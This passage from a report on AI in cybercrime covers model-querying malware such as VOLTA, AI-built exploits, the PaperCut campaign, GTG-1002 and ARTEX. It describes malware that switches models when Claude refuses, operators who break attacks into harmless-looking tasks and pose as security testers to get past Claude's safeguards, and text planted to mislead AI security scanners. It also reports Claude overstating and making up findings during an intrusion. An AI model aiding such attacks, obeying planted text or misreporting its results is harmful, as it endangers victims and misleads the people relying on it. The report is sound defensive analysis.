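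The second sample, self-named VOLTA-AUTODOXER, uses a model for work closer to that of the access broker who sorts through stolen logins. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes an infostealer that takes the usual passwords, cookies, payment cards and wallets, then assembles a file on the victim. It uses the stolen sessions to add to the file, for example by searching the victim's Gmail for receipts that confirm a home address, downloading food-delivery orders, and looking up the value of their account on the game platform Roblox.

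VOLTA sends the file to Claude through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Claude has to rank the victim's valuables by how easily a criminal could turn them into money, rate each as low, medium or high, and assess the victim's security habits. It also has to look for connections, such as a password based on a surname or a university. If Claude's reply contains words typical of a refusal, VOLTA sends the job to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

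TechRadar's *This new Windows malware steals all your data* says that VOLTA ranks victims by value. Fetterman describes a narrower feature that ranks one person's assets, though a buyer with a thousand such reports could easily rank the people too. UT Austin RSOC's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* describes Dolphin X, a criminal kit with 329 advertised features. Its seller claims that it gives each victim a risk score and emails a ranked list of victims every morning.

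Sorting stolen data is a sensible job for a model because infostealers collect far more than their operators can read. Missing a detail in one victim's file does the thief little harm, whereas a faulty encryption script can ruin an attack. VOLTA also works without AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude*, a copy with no OpenRouter key still sends the stolen file to its operator over Telegram.

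VOLTA has six blank fields for details such as the customer's Telegram channel and API keys, so Talos thinks the author sells made-to-order copies. Talos has not said where it found the malware or how many computers the malware infected, and The Indian Express reports that it is unclear whether anyone has used it.

### The dispute over Google's report

In November 2025, Google published an account of PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and in its summary declared "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Goodin (2025) responded in Ars Technica with *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work and are easily detected*. He reported that all five programs used familiar methods and that even simple signature-based products could catch them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont told him that anyone who had paid developers for such malware would be asking for a refund.

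Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, criticised PROMPTFLUX in particular. Its prompt did not explain how the new code should avoid antivirus software, and whoever wrote it seemed to assume that Gemini could do this without instructions. Nothing in the program ensured that a new version worked or differed from the old one.

Much of this was already in the body of Google's report. Google labelled PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock "experimental" and said that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a victim. It listed the other three as seen in real operations, but they do different things. FRUITSHELL contains text meant to mislead AI security scanners and does not consult a model itself. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, a method that became better known through an attack on the Nx software project. That leaves PROMPTSTEAL, which Google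 called its first sighting of malware querying a model in live operations, and one program from one group is weak evidence of a new phase.

The critics also went too far. Their claim that these programs "fail to work" does not fit PROMPTSTEAL, which a state hacking group had used against Ukraine and was still improving. Their finding that security products catch these programs is less reassuring because security companies add signatures soon after a sample becomes public. A more useful measure would be how many products caught each program on the day it was first used.

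The criticism that this malware is crude also fits other samples. Unit 42 coined the phrase "AI theater" for an infostealer that sends four kinds of request to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In response to one, the model names a way to avoid detection, which the malware writes to a log file but never uses. In response to another, the model chooses how long the malware should pause, between one and five seconds. The malware saves the log on the victim's desktop and writes in it that the AI integration is "100% operational". It is set to send the stolen data back to the same computer, so this may have been a test build.

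Arctic Wolf, another security firm, examined 22,331 files and found signs of model calls during execution in roughly 8% of them. It calls much of this use relatively primitive, such as generating names and messages. The 8% figure applies to Arctic Wolf's own collection, not to malware in general, but it means the design has spread well beyond the few named programs.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was more cautious, saying it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI malware. Samples since then are better engineered. PROMPTSPY and VOLTA use models to interpret cluttered screens or large amounts of personal data, tasks that justify using a model much better than writing a command to copy files does. Their developers also planned for model refusals and cancelled API keys.

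Evidence that attackers use this kind of malware has hardly grown, however. None of the samples after PROMPTSTEAL in the table has a publicly known victim, and Unit 42's study of 405 samples found few AI-related files of any kind on customers' machines. One possible exception is NIK C2, an AI-equipped framework for controlling infected machines. Cisco Talos said in October 2026 that it had seen NIK C2 in the wild. The original fear was that malware would escape detection because a model kept rewriting it, and there is still no public case of this in a real attack.

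### Hunting for keys and prompts

Malware can hide its harmful code by having a model write it, but it can't easily leave out what it needs to reach the model. SentinelOne's laboratory, SentinelLABS, therefore searched VirusTotal for API keys and prompts. The keys can be recognized because Anthropic's begin with the same few characters and OpenAI's contain "OpenAI" in encoded form.

MalTerminal, the program the search turned up that writes ransomware, contacted an OpenAI interface that the company retired in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then. That would make it about a year and a half older than LameHug. Help Net Security calls LameHug the earliest known sample of AI-integrated malware, but it is the earliest known from a real attack.

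Cisco Talos has since automated a broader version of the method. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents the free toolkit that does this, which is unrelated to an attack framework of the same name. CAIRN works on metadata, the information that a service like VirusTotal has already extracted from a file, including readable text, web addresses and the behaviour seen in an isolated test machine. It never downloads or runs the malware.

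Up to 24 filters pick out candidates. One looks for the addresses of AI companies, one for Python programs that load common AI libraries, and another for software that runs a model on the local machine. That last filter matters for programs like PromptLock, which use no commercial key and which a search for keys alone would miss. A further filter looks for text addressed to AI systems that analyse malware, such as a comment saying that the file is harmless. Talos traced one such trick to an instructor of security testers. The trick had appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack.

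CAIRN then sorts the candidates into three tiers. The lowest tier means only that a file contains something related to AI, as much legitimate software does. Files in the middle tier combine several traces in a way that suggests AI plays a functional role in an attack. The top tier is for families that analysts have already confirmed and named. This process turned up both CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA.

Malware authors who know this method can make it harder to use. The copy of CLOSEDQUORUM that Talos analysed contained no real keys, though it still contained the companies' addresses and the instructions to the models. VOLTA's author encrypted the customer's credentials, but so weakly that analysts can recover them. A more careful author could also encrypt the prompts properly, or keep them on a server and send them only when the malware runs. The file would then contain little useful evidence, and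 defenders would have to look for unfamiliar programs contacting AI companies. SC Media reports that Talos recommends looking for this contact in combination with other signs, such as similar requests to several models within a short time.

### SesameOp, which used OpenAI as a mailbox

Malware that contacts an AI company's servers is not necessarily using a model. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders were investigating an intrusion that had lasted for months when they found SesameOp, a backdoor that communicated with OpenAI. Microsoft (2025), in *SesameOp*, explains that the malware used the Assistants API, a service that lets developers build chatbots and store text and files for them. The operators left encrypted commands in an account there. SesameOp collected, decrypted and ran them, then put the encrypted results back in the same account, without a model writing or choosing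 anything.

Unlike most of the programs in this section, SesameOp was used in a real attack, but counting it as AI malware would be a mistake. It used OpenAI's API to relay commands, as attackers have long done with Slack, Telegram and online file storage, because the traffic looks like normal business. A search for AI companies' addresses could well find it, but it can be told apart because it contains a key and no prompt. Microsoft reported it to OpenAI, which disabled the key and the account.

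## AI that finds flaws and writes exploits: the two-factor bypass and exploit_agent

Intruders without a stolen password often get in through a software flaw. To use the flaw, they need an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix, or patch. An n-day is a flaw that is already public and usually patched, but still open on machines whose owners have not installed the update.

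Security researchers forecast that AI models would help attackers find unknown flaws and turn each new patch into an exploit so quickly that companies would have little time to install the patch. In April 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the changes under way would "almost certainly" bring "meaningful shifts" within a year. On ODNI's scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, but "meaningful shifts" is so vague that the forecast could hardly be wrong. Google also expected the gap between the publication of a flaw and its mass exploitation to keep shrinking. The gap had already shrunk, partly because Chinese espionage groups had become better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them, so a shorter gap is not in itself evidence that AI is helping attackers.

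### The two-factor bypass of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web page. Google did not name the program. Two-factor authentication requires a user who has entered the right password to prove their identity in another way, such as with a code from a phone. Several prominent criminals were planning to use the script, among other tools, to attack many organisations at once.

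The script was useful only to someone who already had a valid username and password. Brokers sell stolen passwords cheaply, and two-factor authentication exists largely to stop the people who buy them, so needing a password is a smaller obstacle than it sounds.

The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which the developer had hardcoded. In a hypothetical example, a program requires the second code from everyone except users who seem to connect from inside the company, because its developer assumed that no outsider could appear to do so. Older tools are bad at finding this sort of mistake because the code does exactly what its developer intended. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes, but this program never crashes. A static analyser searches the code for known dangerous patterns, such as unchecked text from a stranger reaching a database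 command, and this code contains none.

A language model can read the code that enforces the second factor, infer that the check should apply to everyone, and notice that the exception contradicts that. Google thinks the best models are getting better at this, although they still struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The script was full of tutorial-style explanatory notes and had detailed help menus and textbook formatting. It also gave the flaw a made-up score on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

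These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A criminal who had spotted the flaw by reading the code could have asked a chatbot to write the script and got the same notes and invented score. The argument that AI found the flaw rests mostly on its type, and human reviewers find flaws of that type too.

Nobody has reported a victim. Google said its discovery may have prevented the attack, and it worked with the program's maker on the flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably also hindered the attack.

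In the same report, Google described attackers using AI models to examine flaws that were already public. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether published proofs of concept worked. Google thinks the group could not practically manage so many exploits without AI.

### What a patch gives away

An n-day takes far less searching than a zero-day because the maker's own patch points to it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026) compares the method to a game of spot the difference. The attacker puts the old version of a program beside the new one and looks at the lines that changed. If the new version checks who is asking before it deletes a file and the old one did not, a stranger can probably delete files on any server still running the old version. The attacker then has to work out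 how an outside request can reach the code that deletes files, and write code that sends one.

Attackers did all this by hand before language models existed, but the work is slow. A single update may contain one security fix among dozens of harmless changes, and makers of commercial software often publish only compiled programs, which are harder to compare. A model can read the changes much faster than a person. According to Google, AI suits n-days better than zero-days because the model only has to read two versions of the code and the maker's notes, instead of an entire program that may have no serious flaw.

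Defenders' use of AI adds to the supply of n-days. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

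### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on attackers who let AI agents do more of the work. It described exploit_agent, a system Google's analysts had found on a server its operator had left open to the internet.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) describes a set of agents connected to several models, some commercial and some running locally. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. It worked around the clock, and nobody had to approve an attack. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". Discovery here means working out what a software maker had already fixed, and nothing in the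 published accounts suggests that exploit_agent found a zero-day.

The same server held more ordinary scripts for guessing passwords, installing webshells (hidden pages on a web server through which an intruder can return later) and removing webshells left by rival attackers. Victim data suggested that the operator was interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one described the models' API keys as being for the "exploit_agent pilot". Google has not said who the operator was.

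Headlines overstate how certain it is that exploit_agent broke into anything. The server contained data stolen from victims, so the operator had very probably got into some systems, but could have done so by guessing passwords. The published accounts don't link any stolen file to an exploit that the agents wrote, or give the number of victims. The word "pilot" fits a trial that the operator was still watching. The most likely reading is that exploit_agent attacked real websites and got into some of them, but it could have failed on the great majority.

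### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign against PaperCut, print management software used by schools and offices, is much better documented. GreyNoise (2026), a firm that monitors attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed it almost minute by minute. PaperCut published an advisory about two flaws on 27 August 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) adds that the company had confirmed attackers were already exploiting them and had released emergency patches.

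The attacker, who probably speaks Russian, began with an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August. They downloaded the advisory and the unpatched and patched versions of PaperCut, and searched the internet for published exploits. Seventy minutes later, the attacker's AI tools had compared the two versions and were testing exploits on servers in Africa. The attacker also built a practice network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut and eight invented users. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, the attacker ran commands on a victim's server in Australia, and a little over two hours later they controlled the victim's whole network.

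The main campaign started the next morning. It used hundreds of agents, which ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the servers belonged to schools and other educational institutions, probably because PaperCut sells to so many of them.

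The campaign began four days after the advisory, which is not remarkable, since attackers took the same time to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) reports that researchers using AI had working PaperCut exploits within a day. The attacker was fast after starting work, reaching a first victim in four hours, and one operator then easily attacked hundreds. The published exploits the attacker searched for may explain some of this speed. A person was also still involved, as the system stopped at 16:04 to ask permission to continue.

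The agents took credentials from 280 of the 440 servers, but gained full administrative control at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise doesn't treat the other 383 organisations as failures, because the attacker had not yet followed up on all of them. Ordinary defences helped in places, and in at least one case a Cloudflare firewall blocked the attack. The agents were also hard to control. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the compromised servers were in eight of them.

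### How many flaws attackers exploit

The PaperCut attacks were one campaign, but the forecasts were about attacks in general. Google published its counts of recorded and exploited flaws on 30 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) and Help Net Security give the main figures.

| Google's count | All of 2025 | January–August 2026 |
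| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

Press accounts differ on what doubled. The number of newly published flaws doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) says that exploitation also grew by almost 100%, but a rise from 10.5 exploited flaws a month to 18 is about 70%. According to Help Net Security's summary, Google's November report found that both disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August, a comparison within 2026 rather than between years. Zero-days rose by less than 40%.

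Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and about 7 in 2026. Exploited n-days grew much faster than zero-days and account for most of the increase. Google said it was "possible" that attackers find AI more useful for turning published fixes into exploits than for finding new flaws, a phrase that TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) quotes in its headline. The data fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because Google did not count how many of the exploits involved AI.

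The monthly numbers are also small enough for one busy group or one maker's release schedule to shift them. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August 2026, which may be the start of a trend or just a bad month. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the rise in zero-days has been small either because models are not yet good enough to find many important ones, or because governments and brokers are finding them with AI and keeping quiet. He thinks the second explanation is less likely because so many researchers are also using AI to hunt for zero-days. Still, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, warns that its figures cover only those that someone detected and disclosed.

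The number of published flaws is a poor measure of danger. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) gives the example of the Linux kernel, which accounts for about 5,000 entries in Google's data, none of them an exploited zero-day. Automated numbering of flaws inflates the total. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a higher share, 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. VulnCheck, a firm that keeps a list of exploited flaws, found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026 and divided that by the number of new flaws. AI helps researchers find and report flaws in large numbers, so the share can fall even while attackers exploit more flaws than before. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list in all of 2025, an average of 442 per half-year,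 so 495 is a rise of about 12%. That is far below Google's 70%, and since neither firm sees all exploitation, the true rate of growth is uncertain.

The speed of exploitation is hard to measure too. GreyNoise cites a finding by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, that the average time to exploit a flaw has become negative, meaning attacks begin, on average, before the flaw is public. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited almost 29% of the flaws on its 2025 list on or before publication day. Zero-days lower the average time to exploit, so it doesn't measure how fast attackers turn a patch into an exploit, which is what the forecast was about.

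VulnCheck (2026) counted 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software. Only 126 of these findings had become published entries, and attackers had exploited one. Low exploitation is to be expected while most findings remain unpublished.

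### Exploits that do not work

Counts of exploits are even less reliable than counts of flaws. VulnCheck (2026) recorded more than 14,000 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025, a 16.5% increase in its coverage of such flaws over the previous year. It attributes part of the rise to AI-written proofs of concept, many of which do not work or are fake. Attackers had exploited only 1% of the 2025 flaws by the end of that year.

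In one case, the makers of PHP, the programming language behind many websites, released patches for two flaws on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of proofs of concept then appeared online, and none of them worked. According to Help Net Security, the security community had to check each one. Defenders can't ignore them, because a single working exploit would be urgent news.

The many broken AI-written exploits posted online are weak evidence that models can't write working ones, because people can post an exploit without testing it. Attackers with a real target soon find out whether theirs works. The PaperCut attacker tested exploits on both patched and unpatched servers, and exploit_agent ran its drafts against websites. An agent that tests its own exploits can discard the failures automatically.

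### Was Claude Mythos's hacking ability overstated?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and had been released without disaster. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed the two abilities separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

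Epoch AI largely agreed with Anthropic on writing exploits. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference.

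The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and organisations that spend far more on searching for flaws will find more with any decent tool. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

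Epoch AI also looked at curl, a widely used program for transferring data that AI scanners had already checked repeatedly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. However, one heavily checked program may not be typical, and other partners, including Mozilla, were more impressed. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Its skill at writing exploits helps with this, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

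In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that its own tests showed continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in full in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The strongest evidence in Epoch AI's review concerns the skill that n-day attacks need. Two of its main tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, give the model a description of a real flaw and require it to produce an exploit. This is roughly the position of an attacker who has just compared a patch with the old code. Epoch AI expects that if this ability became widely available, companies would have to install patches much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Less than three months later, the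 PaperCut campaign used a DeepSeek model and hacking tools that anyone can download.

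## Intrusions run by AI agents: GTG-1002 and ARTEX

Most of the work of an intrusion comes after an exploit has let the intruder into a network. Security firms, including Trend Micro, forecast that AI agents would take over this work too. In the fullest version of the forecast, a person only names a target and a goal, and agents do everything from the first scan to the theft of the data, at many organisations at once.

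The forecast covers both speed and autonomy, but evidence of speed is not necessarily evidence of autonomy. Agents can make an attack much faster while a person still makes every important decision.

Check Point gave an early warning in September 2025 about HexStrike-AI, a free tool for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, AI agents used the tool to run more than 150 existing security programs, and Check Point thought it could cut days or weeks of work to under ten minutes. Check Point's evidence of criminal use was talk on underground forums about attacking new flaws in Citrix's networking products, which only weakly suggests that anyone had succeeded.

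### How an orchestrating agent divides the work

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long intrusion soon exceeds that limit, so developers split the work among several agents. An orchestrator, or planner, receives the target and the goal. It breaks the goal into small tasks and gives each one to another agent, which does the task and reports back. The orchestrator decides what to do next.

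If the intruder who bought the accountant's password at the machine-tool maker works alone, he can do only one thing at a time, whether listing the computers, searching the shared folders or trying out passwords. An orchestrator could have one agent list the computers while another searches the folders. If the second agent finds an administrator's password, the orchestrator can have a third check which machines accept it while the other two keep working. If no machine accepts it, the orchestrator uses its record of the agents' findings to pick another route.

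The agents rarely need new hacking methods. They run the scanners and password crackers that human testers use, read the output and choose the next command. Many connect to these programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

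The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude divided each attack into technical tasks and passed them to other instances of Claude, while the framework tracked progress across sessions lasting several days. Each task looked like ordinary security work on its own, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
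| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | very little | which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | mapped the networks of several targets at once | whether to move on to an attack |
| Exploitation | found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | whether to use an exploit |
| Moving through the network | collected credentials and tested where they worked | whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
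| Collecting data | searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value | what to copy out and keep |
| Documentation | recorded each step | whether to hand access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed and volume of the requests, which reached several operations per second, and on how much more data Claude read than wrote. That ratio fits an agent sorting stolen files better than a chatbot advising a person.

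Anthropic does not explain what the percentage measures. In its examples, Claude works for one to four hours on an exploitation and a person for two to ten minutes, while a database theft takes Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest with each other, people account for about 3 to 5 percent of the total time. Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 percent for people must therefore include something else, perhaps choosing the targets, and it is unclear whether it includes building the framework. The percentage is best read as a rough estimate. The list of human decisions, which includes approving every escalation, is better evidence of how autonomous the campaign was.

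The attackers also had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller for tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent can test a password by trying to log in, but it has no equally simple way to check whether a stolen document is important.

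### The objection that outsiders could not check it

Anthropic's 13-page account contains almost nothing that an outsider could verify. It names no victims, gives no grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state, and lists no internet addresses or file hashes that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and the account argues that defenders need Claude because attackers can misuse it.

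Some of these criticisms have fair answers. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and the authorities and shared information with industry partners, so some people outside the company could compare its account with their own evidence. Security firms rarely name victims. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. But this does not explain why Anthropic published no addresses, or why it gave a percentage without saying how it calculated the figure.

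Incident responders have since reported similar cases. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had taken over an organisation's cloud servers and run agents on them. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, in under six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials. The agents managed the scanning and fixed errors without manual help.

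Unit 42 handled a ransomware case in which one person used commercial models and a set of agents for everything from reconnaissance to extortion. Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026) puts the total time at under ten hours, compared with about two weeks for a human crew. The intruder left the victim an 80-page security audit of the attack. These cases make Anthropic's general account of GTG-1002 much easier to believe, though they can't confirm its details.

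### ARTEX, a ready-made framework

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published a free one, ARTEX, and said it was only for authorised penetration testing.

ARTEX is a harness, software that gives a model tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that assigns tasks. It contains no model of its own. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how an operator enters a target and an objective in ordinary language, then watches the agents on a dashboard and steps in when necessary.

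By late September, a single attacker was using ARTEX against South Korean banks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address, which hosted ARTEX and a document of instructions for Claude Code. The document mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left ARTEX configuration files and records of Claude Code sessions open to anyone. The attacker mostly used ARTEX to find flaws and break in, and asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups where stolen Korean data was for sale. Two banks reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people.

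The press described two entry points, a service that brokers used to check on loans and a system that supported employees' work on their phones. Neither was a main banking application. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later said that ARTEX was particularly good at finding neglected systems like these. A human attacker might not bother to test hundreds of minor websites, but an agent can do it with little effort.

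Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises the alert the FBI issued on 13 November 2026. Various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, health care, energy and other industries. The FBI warned that the tool lets small groups run several campaigns at once and people with little expertise carry out complex attacks.

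The FBI also found that Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, dominated on attackers' installations. An ARTEX operator who loses an account, as GTG-1002 did when Anthropic banned its accounts, can connect a different model.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October because of the abuse. By then other people had copies, and some have released modified versions, including a commercial one called ARTEX PRO. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, of which 1,608 were still open to the internet in November. Shivam notes that the true number could be higher, since some installations sit behind firewalls. But the count doesn't distinguish attackers from legitimate testers.

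### Privileged access in under three hours

The best-known ARTEX campaign is the work of Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to Microsoft's account of 21 October, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), the group had attacked hundreds of organisations since September. Most of the attacks failed, but in several cases the group gained administrator-level access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

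One victim was ConnectWise, which makes software for companies that manage other firms' computers. Storm-0940 gained control of the accounts that ConnectWise's cloud applications used to log in to customers' tenants, the separate areas that organisations have within a service such as Microsoft 365. With an application's stolen credentials, the group could enter many tenants at once without any employee having to type a password.

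The number of victims is easy to exaggerate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the FBI said the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft said the group attempted to sign in to that many. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later, Huntress had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successes.

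Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute should also be treated with caution, because it matches the peak rate of a separate attack in which the group tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. That attack produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes. Tom's Hardware describes more than 200 sign-ins to the ConnectWise tenants in under four minutes, which is closer to 50 a minute.

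Even that part may not have needed much AI. Huntress saw the attackers go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, as a simple script with a list would. Nobody has explained how the group stole ConnectWise's credentials, so a person may have carried out the most important step. Microsoft's evidence supports the claim that ARTEX helped the group work quickly, but shows little about how much the agents decided for themselves.

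### Vapor Panda

Better evidence on that question comes from another Chinese-linked group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, because CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the group's instructions to the agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and US defence companies.

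An operator wrote to the agents in Chinese at decision points and supplied material that they could not have found alone. When the agents attacked a Greek government body, for example, the operator gave them authentication keys from a 2022 copy of its mail server's directory. The victim had probably never replaced the keys, and the agents used them to read people's mail.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the group went on to install a backdoor or explore the network at nine organisations. It estimates that about 140 organisations were compromised. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this estimate includes cases where CrowdStrike saw signs of a successful intrusion but had only moderate confidence in them. Nine is a safe minimum, and the true number probably lies between the two.

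Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person typing commands rarely manages more than 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of an agent's commands lead nowhere, so the higher rate does not mean that ARTEX worked 37 times faster. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, some 60,000 times as many as PromptLock used for a complete simulated attack. This is probably partly because agents reread their records before each decision. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Vapor Panda may have kept its costs down by running models on its own machines.

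Researchers disagree about how skilled ARTEX's users are. Google's Rohit Nambiar called the activity a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's tools. Meyers says Vapor Panda was already sophisticated before it had AI. Both can be right, since a free tool attracts users of all skill levels. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that police arrested seven suspected members of a South Korean gang over the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

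CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of that increase could come from analysts learning to recognise ARTEX. But South Korean police, Microsoft and Google were finding cases at the same time, so better detection probably doesn't explain all of it.

### CAIRN, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI

Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes CAIRN (not the Cisco Talos toolkit of the same name), one of several rivals to ARTEX. Its agents observe the system they are attacking, assess what they know, choose an action, carry it out, and repeat the cycle using the result. Google linked CAIRN to intrusions against US aerospace targets.

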